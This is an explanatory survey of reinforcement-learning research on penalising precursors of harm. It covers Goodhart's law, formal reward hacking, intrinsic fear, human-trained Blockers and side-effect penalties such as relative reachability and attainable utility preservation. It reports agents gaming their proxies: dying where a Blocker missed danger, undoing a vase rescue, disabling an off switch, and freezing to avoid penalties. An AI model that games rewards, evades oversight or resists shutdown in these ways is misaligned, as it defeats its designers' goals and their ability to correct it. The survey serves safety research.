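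For a penalty, the equivalent of a clinical trial is a pair of training runs, one with the penalty and one without. A log in which crashes follow precursors, however long, is equivalent only to patient-level evidence. It can show that precursors predict crashes, but not that penalising them reduces crashes. Designers have rarely had stronger evidence when choosing what to penalise.

Even good evidence from trials can go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival across 10 early trials, but only 46 per cent across a later set of 22. Buyse and colleagues link this to the growing number of treatments available after progression. Ellenberg adds that a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another that acts differently. By the same reasoning, a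 precursor that tracked harm when engineers improved the brakes may not track it when they penalise the agent for the precursor.

Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, try to quantify the risk. They take several completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, fit a curve relating the two in each treatment group, and estimate how much the curve varies between trials. For a new trial that measured only the surrogate, they draw many plausible curves and count how often these curves imply that the treatment is harmful. A designer with several past training runs could do the same, provided the new run resembles the past runs about as closely as they resemble each other.

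### Goodhart's law

Drug molecules don't look for ways to improve a blood test, whereas a learning algorithm searches for whatever raises the reward. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both set out Manheim and Garrabrant's division of this law into four mechanisms:

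- Regressional: the proxy is an imperfect measure, so the policy with the fewest precursors probably owes part of its lead to error and is less safe than it looks.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the agent into situations where the old relationship no longer holds, such as the back road.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers are both longer and better, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.
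- Adversarial: the agent games the measure itself, for instance by evading a detector.

Over-optimising a measure can be merely useless for the true goal, or it can damage that goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. When the measure is a precursor, one unmonitored route to the harm with a very high risk may therefore matter more than many small inaccuracies.

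### Almost every proxy can be hacked in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

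Here J is a policy's expected return. In the route example, moving one trip from the shortcut to the back road removes one precursor but adds 0.02 expected harms, so the pair is hackable.

Their main theorem is that if the agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Outside these cases, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies with a nearly optimal proxy return doesn't help, because such changes are still possible among them.

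Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent must instead choose from a finite list of policies, some unhackable, non-trivial proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition that rules out a degenerate case. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans whole rooms in a house whose attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because that proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

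Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It treats a tiny reversal, or one that no learning algorithm would ever find, the same as a disastrous one. Practically every penalty on a precursor is hackable in this sense, so the definition can't help a designer choose between such penalties.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the observation that designers pick a proxy because it seems to work for the behaviour they have in mind. They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a *reference policy*, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

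In one traffic simulator, the goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate for ordinary driving. But automated cars trained on the proxy blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway while the cars behind them on the ramps never arrived.

Since the correlation broke down where the new policy did things that human drivers hardly ever do, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising departure from the reference policy. They prove that

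$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi, \tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where R is the true reward, R̃ the proxy, and each σ the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The left side is the true improvement. The right side is the improvement on the proxy minus a charge for unfamiliar behaviour. The term χ² measures how many times more often the new policy does things than the reference policy did, averaged over what the new policy does, minus one.

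The route example illustrates the bound if we change it so that the agent takes the back road once in 1,000 episodes before the penalty. The true reward is minus the risk of harm, the proxy is minus the number of flags, and the correlation between them is 0.95.

| | Before the penalty | Moves 80 trips to the main road | Moves 80 trips to the back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 899 | 979 | 899 |
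| Shortcut (flagged) | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Back road | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| Expected harms | 1.03 | 0.23 | 2.63 |
| χ² | 0 | 0.07 | 6.46 |
| What the bound guarantees | – | At least 0.61 fewer harms | At most 1.65 more harms |

The two new policies have the same number of precursors, so a penalty on the flag alone is the same for both. The χ² term differs between them because one uses the back road 81 times as often as before.

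The theorem requires that anything the new policy does, the reference policy also does at least sometimes. In the original example, the agent had never used the back road, so there is no guarantee, even though the correlation between the flag and the risk was 1. A designer also has to know r, which is hard to estimate when harms are rare. The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy, so a new policy that does no worse than a dangerous reference policy may still be dangerous.

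The remedy worked well in experiments. In the traffic simulator, the true reward (in thousands) was −57.4 after training on the proxy alone, −2.28 for the reference policy and −1.15 with the χ² penalty. A simulator of insulin treatment showed why the penalty should cover the states an agent reaches as well as its actions. Giving slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising only differences in actions did slightly worse than the reference policy, while including states did much better. But these results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength.

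### Newer theory

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. This gives a tighter bound. In the table's example, it guarantees 0.79 fewer harms for the move to the main road, out of a true reduction of 0.80. Across five simulated environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. The method still requires assuming a value for r, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad for behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

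Designers can also correct the proxy or limit how hard the agent optimises it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that fully optimises the repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the true reward often rises at first, then falls, as an agent trains on a proxy. It derives a rule for stopping before the fall, given a limit on how far the two rewards differ. However, stopping early can miss real improvement.

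Some of the newer results are negative. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must under-invest in whatever those measurements omit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory of Skalse and colleagues to learned models of the environment, which matters for precursors that a model has to predict, such as irrecoverable states. Even with a correct reward, an imperfect model will almost always rank some pair of policies the wrong way round. In this setting, limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does not prevent the problem in general. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which a looser standard that tolerates small errors can be met.

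### Tests for a proposed precursor

A designer can run most of these tests in a simulator or a small pilot before penalising a precursor in full training.

1. Block the precursor by force and count harms. If the harm rate doesn't change, the two may only share a cause.
2. List what the agent could do instead and estimate the risk of each alternative. On average, the replacement has to be safer than the behaviour it replaces.
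3. Train a pilot agent with the penalty, then compare harm rates separately for episodes with and without the precursor. If either rate has risen, the precursor count now understates the danger. In the route example, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the overall rise in harm would take about 11,000 episodes with the penalty and 11,000 without.
4. Repeat the pilot with different tasks and penalty sizes, and check that larger falls in the precursor go with larger falls in harm.
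5. Measure how often the trained agent does things that were rare or absent in the data linking the precursor to the harm.
6. Find out whether people or safety systems act on the warning, and whether they would still step in if it became rarer.

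## Games and robot simulators: learned models of danger

Games and robot simulators are the easiest places to test whether penalising a precursor reduces harm. The program records every lost life, fall and collision, so researchers can train agents with and without the penalty and compare exact counts.

In these experiments, the researchers decide what counts as a harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, acknowledge that nobody minds if an agent dies millions of times while learning an Atari game, so they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In the table-tennis game Pong, they chose the paddle coming near the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the normal game. Such an experiment can show whether a penalty prevents the chosen outcome, but not whether the researchers left out an outcome that would matter in the real world. A simulator also contains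 an unmonitored route to harm only if somebody has built one.

### How intrinsic fear works

Lipton and colleagues published their method, intrinsic fear, in 2016 and revised it in 2018. It trains a danger model alongside the deep Q-network that chooses the actions. The danger model, F, takes a state and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe within k steps. They call k the *fear radius*. Training has three parts:

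1. After a catastrophe, the k states before it go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all of its states count as danger.
2. After every move, the danger model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with a label of 1 for danger and 0 for safe.
3. The Q-network trains on its usual store of experience, but towards a lower target.

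Ordinary Q-learning adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. Intrinsic fear subtracts the danger score of that next state, multiplied by a *fear factor* λ:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The formula in the paper omits γ, which is the same as not discounting. With a fear factor λ of 0.5, moving into a state with a score of 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.3. The penalty is not potential-based, so it can change the best policy. Large fear factors made training unstable, so Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to its full value over a set number of steps.

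The danger buffer is meant to counter *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of deep Q-networks to forget old crashes. Because catastrophes are rare, the buffer can keep its records permanently, and drawing half of each batch from it stops safe examples from outnumbering them.

Equal sampling makes the score overstate the real probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that 1 per cent of the states an agent visits are danger states. A state that is equally typical of both buffers gets a score of 0.5, although its real chance of being a danger state is 1 per cent. The fear factor therefore multiplies a relative score, so a designer can't set it by working out the expected loss from a crash.

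### What the penalty can cost

A penalty on danger could make the agent worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits this loss. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the danger model is accurate, and that an optimal policy for the original task, π\*, enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. If π̃ is the best policy under the penalty and η is the average reward per step on the original task, then

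$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ \ge\ \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

The proof compares π̃ with π\*. If the agent kept following π\*, the penalty would lower its reward by at most λε per step. Since π̃ is the best policy under the penalty, its penalised reward is at least as high as that of π\*, and its reward on the original task is at least as high as its penalised reward.

The guarantee is much weaker for large fear factors. If ε is 0.02, the loss on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most 0.01 for λ = 0.5, which Lipton and colleagues used for Atari games, and at most 0.8 for λ = 40, which they used for a simpler game. If ε is above 0.025, the bound for λ = 40 exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The real loss may be far smaller, because these bounds are for the worst case.

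Theorem 1 doesn't establish how many catastrophes the penalty prevents. The same comparison of π̃ with π\* implies that π̃ spends no more time in the danger zone than π\*, but each visit may become more likely to end in a catastrophe.

A second theorem covers the loss caused by errors in the danger model. This loss is proportional to λ and shrinks as the number of training examples grows, if the examples come from the same behaviour the model will be used to assess. In practice, the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so an appendix adds a term for this change. The term shrinks only as the behaviour settles, regardless of the number of training examples.

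### Results on five games

Lipton and colleagues designed the simplest game, Adventure Seeker, to expose forgetting. A player stands on a hill and moves left or right by about a hundredth of the hill's width each turn. The reward increases with height, but the player falls off if it goes past the top. An ordinary deep Q-network soon learned to turn back in time, but with more training it came to move right every turn and fell off. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

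In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of moves while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the danger model's score rose only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, its score was often between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate scores helped the agent. They settled on a radius of 20, and the agents with intrinsic fear did far better than those without it.

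They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, with a radius of 5, a fear factor of 0.5 and every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more points and lost fewer lives than the ordinary agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross.

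In Seaquest, a diving game, the agent with intrinsic fear scored much higher than the ordinary agent but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest it may have found a way to trade lives for points. It may have entered fewer danger states but died more often in each, or entered as many as the ordinary agent because the points outweighed the penalty. Counts of deaths and points can't distinguish these explanations, but a count of visits to danger states would help.

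The method defines danger states so that one preceded every death in Seaquest. In a log of past games, these states would therefore have looked like ideal precursors, yet penalising them did not make deaths rarer. The higher score shows that the penalty helped the agent learn the game, which is separate from making it safer.

Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often, without a danger model. The resulting agent did no better than the ordinary one, which suggests that an agent needs a warning in the states before a catastrophe as well as a memory of the catastrophe itself.

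### Human intervention and forgetting

Saunders and colleagues compared penalties with blocking. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any action about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the person. Whenever the person or the Blocker stopped an action, the agent also received a penalty. Besides Pong, they used Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and Road Runner, where it was losing a life on the first level. The agent could avoid all of these catastrophes at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the games.

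In the comparison condition, the person blocked catastrophes at first, but afterwards the agent received only the penalty. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the highest return an agent could achieve, and in Road Runner it was 15,000 points larger, so no later reward could make a catastrophe worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalty greatly reduced that number, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

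To find out why, the researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe. They tested it with learning on and off, and had it either sample actions from its policy or always take the most probable one.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Random choice | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning off | 0.003 | 0 |

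The researchers attribute the catastrophic actions mainly to forgetting, not random choices, because the rate fell only when they switched off learning. Having the agent take the most probable action while it was still learning did not lower the rate. During continued training, the probability the policy gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

Blocking worked better because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. With the Blocker, agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Pong, the Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for causing catastrophes, though the underlying policy was still unsafe.

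In Road Runner, the Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50. An earlier version failed because of a loophole in the game. Dying at the right moment sends the player back through part of the first level, where the agent can earn more than on the second. The early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it there. This looked different from the training examples, and the Blocker seems not to have recognised it. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

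Until then, deaths had been rare when the Blocker raised few alarms. Training then rewarded the agent for dying in situations the Blocker didn't recognise as dangerous. The same network controlled both the blocking and the penalty, so when it missed a danger, it neither blocked the action nor penalised the agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

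The human labour needed to train the Blocker is the time per label, times the frames per catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes required for training. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempts one only about every 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples from it would take about 110 days of labelling.

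### Learning which states are irreversible

A robot that knocks an object off its table can't keep practising until somebody puts the object back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) penalises such irreversible states, which a classifier learns to recognise from examples. A designer can also write a penalty on irreversible change by hand.

When the agent enters a state labelled irreversible, its reward drops to slightly below the lowest task reward and stays there until a reset. Any action that leads into such a state is therefore worse than any that avoids it. The bound of Thomas and colleagues implies that the penalty can be this small because it starts on entry.

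Labelling a recording takes few checks because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. A person first checks the state at the midpoint. If it is reversible, the mistake came later, and if not, the mistake came at that moment or earlier. Repeating this on the half that contains the mistake finds it in about 10 checks for a recording of 1,000 steps. When the classifier predicts that the agent is probably stuck, the agent requests a reset, and the person labels the latest recording at the same time.

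With a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, the method used about 8,700 labels over 3 million steps. It needed about 750 resets, roughly as many as a version that received the true label at every step. With a simulated arm, it needed 80 resets for moving a mug and 124 for inserting a peg, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. Requests for help also levelled off during training, so agents got stuck less often as they learned.

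A theorem bounds the return lost to classifier errors, but the bound is loose. If the classifier's output is never wrong by more than δ, the loss is at most about 2δ/(1 − γ)² for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, this is less than the highest possible return only if δ is below 0.005, so the bound is informative only if the classifier is almost perfect in every state.

The classifier made many mistakes in another test, a maze with trenches that the agent could fall into but not leave. It correctly marked the route to the goal as safe but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including areas the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues consider this useful because it kept the agent from exploring places irrelevant to the task. But if the goal moved, the agent would have to cross ground that the classifier wrongly treats as a trap. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible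 states first appear late in training, the classifier may misjudge them, delaying the next request for help.

### Too much caution

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, show how early penalties can stop an agent from learning its task. In their example, Island Navigation, the agent must cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping into water. They picked one of four maps at random for each episode. After a few early penalties, a deep Q-network gave almost every square a low value, whether or not it was near water. The agent then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, so it avoided the water but rarely reached the goal.

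When the researchers also gave the network the distance to the nearest water, it learned which squares were dangerous, explored the rest and found the goal. This distance is not normally available, so they trained a model to estimate it. The model predicts how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. It is much like Lipton and colleagues' danger model, but it gives a probability for each range of distances. The agent receives this prediction as an extra input and is not penalised for it, though a separate limit on the harm itself still applies.

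Mani and colleagues added the predictions to four existing safety methods on four simulated tasks. In all 16 combinations, average task performance rose and the average number or rate of violations fell. With one method, constrained policy optimisation, the success rate in a driving simulator rose from 9 to 47 per cent while the total cost of collisions during training fell from 2,715 to 1,997. But in two navigation tasks, violations fell by only 2 to 7 per cent, and results varied a lot between runs.

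Using the prediction as an input avoids one of the main problems with penalties. The agent gets no reward for lowering the danger score, so training gives it no direct reason to find states that the model wrongly rates as safe. The prediction can still be wrong. For example, the model rates the entrance to a long one-way track that ends in disaster as safe because the disaster is many steps away.

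A penalty can also make an agent less careful. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated pavement where stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty. The danger model learned from 38 short examples of walking towards the road and 38 of other movements, so the agent didn't have to step into the road first. The agent received a penalty whenever its recent movements resembled the dangerous examples closely enough to pass a threshold. An earlier version compared only single images.

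| Penalty | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) |
|---|---|
| None | 115 |
| Single images | 61 |
| Movements, threshold 0.25 | 129 |
| Movements, threshold 0.60 | 135 |
| Movements, threshold 0.95 | 108 |

With single images, the agent received a penalty at every step, about 0.5 on average, wherever it was. Only ending the episode stopped the penalties, so it walked into the road sooner than an agent with no penalty. Comparing whole movements avoided this. Low and middle thresholds produced longer episodes, but at the highest threshold so few movements triggered a penalty that the agent took more risks.

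However, none of these agents learned the task. Their average task reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.77 for an agent guided by a known good policy. Standing still would also have produced long episodes, so their longer survival isn't evidence that an agent can be both careful and useful.

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, used animals to judge how much caution is reasonable. Eight mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any it caught. Simulated agents did the same task, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. The mice succeeded in 86 per cent of runs and the agents in about 80 per cent. But the mice often waited at the entrance and kept to the walls, while the agents went straight for the goal.

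Replaying the most informative experiences more often sped up learning but barely changed this behaviour, much as Lipton and colleagues had found. Multiplying the penalty for being caught by 200 made the agents take more varied paths and follow walls, but they still didn't wait. Han and colleagues then penalised states where estimated Q values varied widely between actions. This variance rose sharply when the robot appeared, so it served as a warning sign without a separate danger model. After training with both changes, agents paused at the start in about 32 per cent of runs, compared with 0 per cent before and 28 per cent for mice. Their average trip lengthened from 7 to 14 steps, the same as for mice.

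These figures show that the agents behaved more like mice, but not that they were caught less often. Q values can also differ widely because one action leads to a large reward, so the penalty may steer agents away from good opportunities as well as dangers. The result was sensitive to the penalty's weight. Agents were too cautious when it was high and reckless when it was low.

### Combining fear with expert help

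Recent driving research tries to make the danger signal depend more closely on what the car is about to do. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier method, FNI-RL, because its fear signal depends only on the current state. Such a signal is the same whether the car brakes or accelerates, so it can't favour one over the other at that moment. It can only discourage the car from getting into the situation. Brain-SAD instead simulates how the car and its neighbours would move over the next few steps.

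*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a method that also looks ahead. SAGE calculates fear as a weighted sum of the predicted chance of a violation and the model's uncertainty about what will happen. It multiplies fear by an adjustable multiplier, as in Lagrangian relaxation, and subtracts the result from the learning target. When fear passes a threshold, an expert controller takes over and the agent learns from the controller's actions. The threshold drops in unfamiliar situations, so the expert takes over sooner.

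The test scenarios were built from recorded traffic. In some, the adversarial ones, other cars behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in. The comparison was SAC, a standard learning algorithm, without a fear signal.

| Collision rate in 100 test scenarios | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE drove only about 5 per cent more slowly than SAC in adversarial traffic, so its improvement doesn't come mainly from lower speed. But SAGE also learned from an expert, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the fear penalty. The task reward subtracted only 1 for a collision, compared with 10 for leaving the road, so a larger penalty on collisions themselves might have closed part of the gap.

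Hu and colleagues then tested SAGE on a real wheeled robot, with 20 runs in each of four indoor layouts. It reached the goal in all 80 runs, compared with 47 for SAC and 70 for a method that learned from expert corrections without a fear signal. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4 per cent. The researchers warn that the fear signal may be unreliable when sensors fail or the situation is very unusual, and the expert might then take over too late.

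## Hand-designed penalties for irreversible change and collision risk

A designer can write the penalty by hand, as a formula that measures how close the agent is to harm. Unlike a learned danger model, this requires no examples of harm, but the designer has to know how to recognise danger. The formula can penalise irreversible change in general when there are too many possible harms to list, or estimate the risk of a specific harm when it is known, as with collisions in driving.

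### Penalties on side effects

A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way, and nobody can list everything it shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for changing the surroundings:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is the *baseline*, the state the designer compares with the actual one. The *deviation measure* d gives the difference between the two, and β is the weight of the penalty. Irreversible change is only a rough precursor of harm, since some harmless tasks require it, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. β must therefore be low enough for a large task reward to outweigh the penalty, but high enough that the agent takes a short detour to protect the vase.

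Krakovna and colleagues tried combinations of baselines and measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Each gridworld has a hidden score that reflects what the designer really wants, where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square and can do so just as fast without touching the dish. But eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. With this baseline, agents using either of the two more refined deviation measures scored 0, compared with 0.8 for an agent with no penalty.

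The *inaction* baseline compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from a belt that will otherwise break it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to lift the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98 on this task.

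The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent receives the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. An action may also do its damage later, as when the agent places a vase on the belt. The method therefore simulates what follows the action and what follows inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either case, and compares the two at every later step.

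This baseline assumes that inaction is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. Vaskov and colleagues' comparison with hard braking has the same weakness when the default policy is poor.

### Measuring how much has changed

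The simplest deviation measure, *unreachability*, asks how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

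R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. If the designer discounts states that take longer to reach, R(x; y) can also be between 0 and 1.

A room where two vases are the only things that can change has four possible arrangements. Breaking one vase makes two of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. In a room with three vases, breaking the third adds only 0.125. The penalty grows with the damage, but each further vase adds half as much as the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct for this.

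The difference mattered in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Both pushes are strictly irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so unreachability penalised them equally and scored 0 with every baseline. Relative reachability scored close to the ideal with all of them.

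In all these tests, the researchers chose the β that gave the best hidden score. A designer who can't list the harms has no such score for choosing β.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea from reaching states to earning rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions besides its task. The agent learns how well it could do on each, and pays for actions that change this:

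$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q_i is the value of an action for auxiliary reward i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards can be random because an action such as breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to reach, probably including those the designer forgot to mention. In small gridworlds, five random rewards were enough to discourage side effects.

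The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalised for gains in ability as much as for losses. This matters when the agent has an off switch. Being switched off lowers the agent's ability to do anything, so disabling the switch counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would allow it. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when penalised only for losses, but left it alone when penalised for any change. However, penalising any change also discourages useful changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the absolute version, for a similar reason.

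A one-step comparison can still give too small a penalty for disabling the off switch. If the agent can disable the switch now or one step later, waiting loses it only one step's worth of ability. With rewards of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996, the unscaled penalty for disabling the switch is then 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being switched off. The version without a model of the environment failed this test, and looking several steps ahead is one remedy.

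The weight λ also has an upper limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can then no longer earn any of the auxiliary rewards, so the penalty for finishing is exactly λ. If finishing earns a reward of 1 and λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

### Side effects in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test built from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent has to build or remove patterns of cells, or find an exit, without disturbing fragile green patterns nearby. The task reward does not depend on the green cells, and the agent can set off a chain of changes just by walking past them.

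In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced from random exploration. They compared this method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
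| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. But the researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to rise as the number of levels grew. In a separate run of the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 per cent.

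They also tried a simple penalty on any difference from the starting state. It did better on side effects in two of the three tasks where nothing moves by itself. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The starting-state baseline again caused the problem, because the world keeps changing whatever the agent does.

Raising the penalty weight made agents more cautious and eventually stopped them from moving at all. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article by the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, examines this trade-off across three SafeLife tasks. Its combined score is 75 times the reward, plus up to 25 for speed, minus 200 times the side effects, and an agent that does nothing scores 0.

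In pattern removal, small penalty weights all had similar effects. Above about 0.35, the reward dropped quickly, and at slightly higher weights side effects fell to near zero because the agent had stopped doing the task. Between these points, both performance and safety were poor. No weight gave a working agent with fewer side effects.

In pattern creation, agents achieved either a fairly high reward or few side effects, and every agent in the sweep scored worse than doing nothing. In navigation, larger penalty weights reduced side effects, but they remained substantial. The agents never reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow patterns, which recover from a disturbance, and avoid the fragile green ones, and a larger penalty can't help an agent that hasn't learned this difference.

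### Time to collision

Driving researchers know which harm they want to prevent, so they can use a more specific formula. *Time to collision* is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds, assuming neither driver changes speed. Researchers who penalise short times to collision also assume that near misses predict crashes.

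Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, trained a controller that accelerates and brakes on the approach to traffic lights. Below a threshold of 4 seconds, it receives

$$f_{TTC} = \left(\frac{TTC}{4}\right)^2 - 1$$

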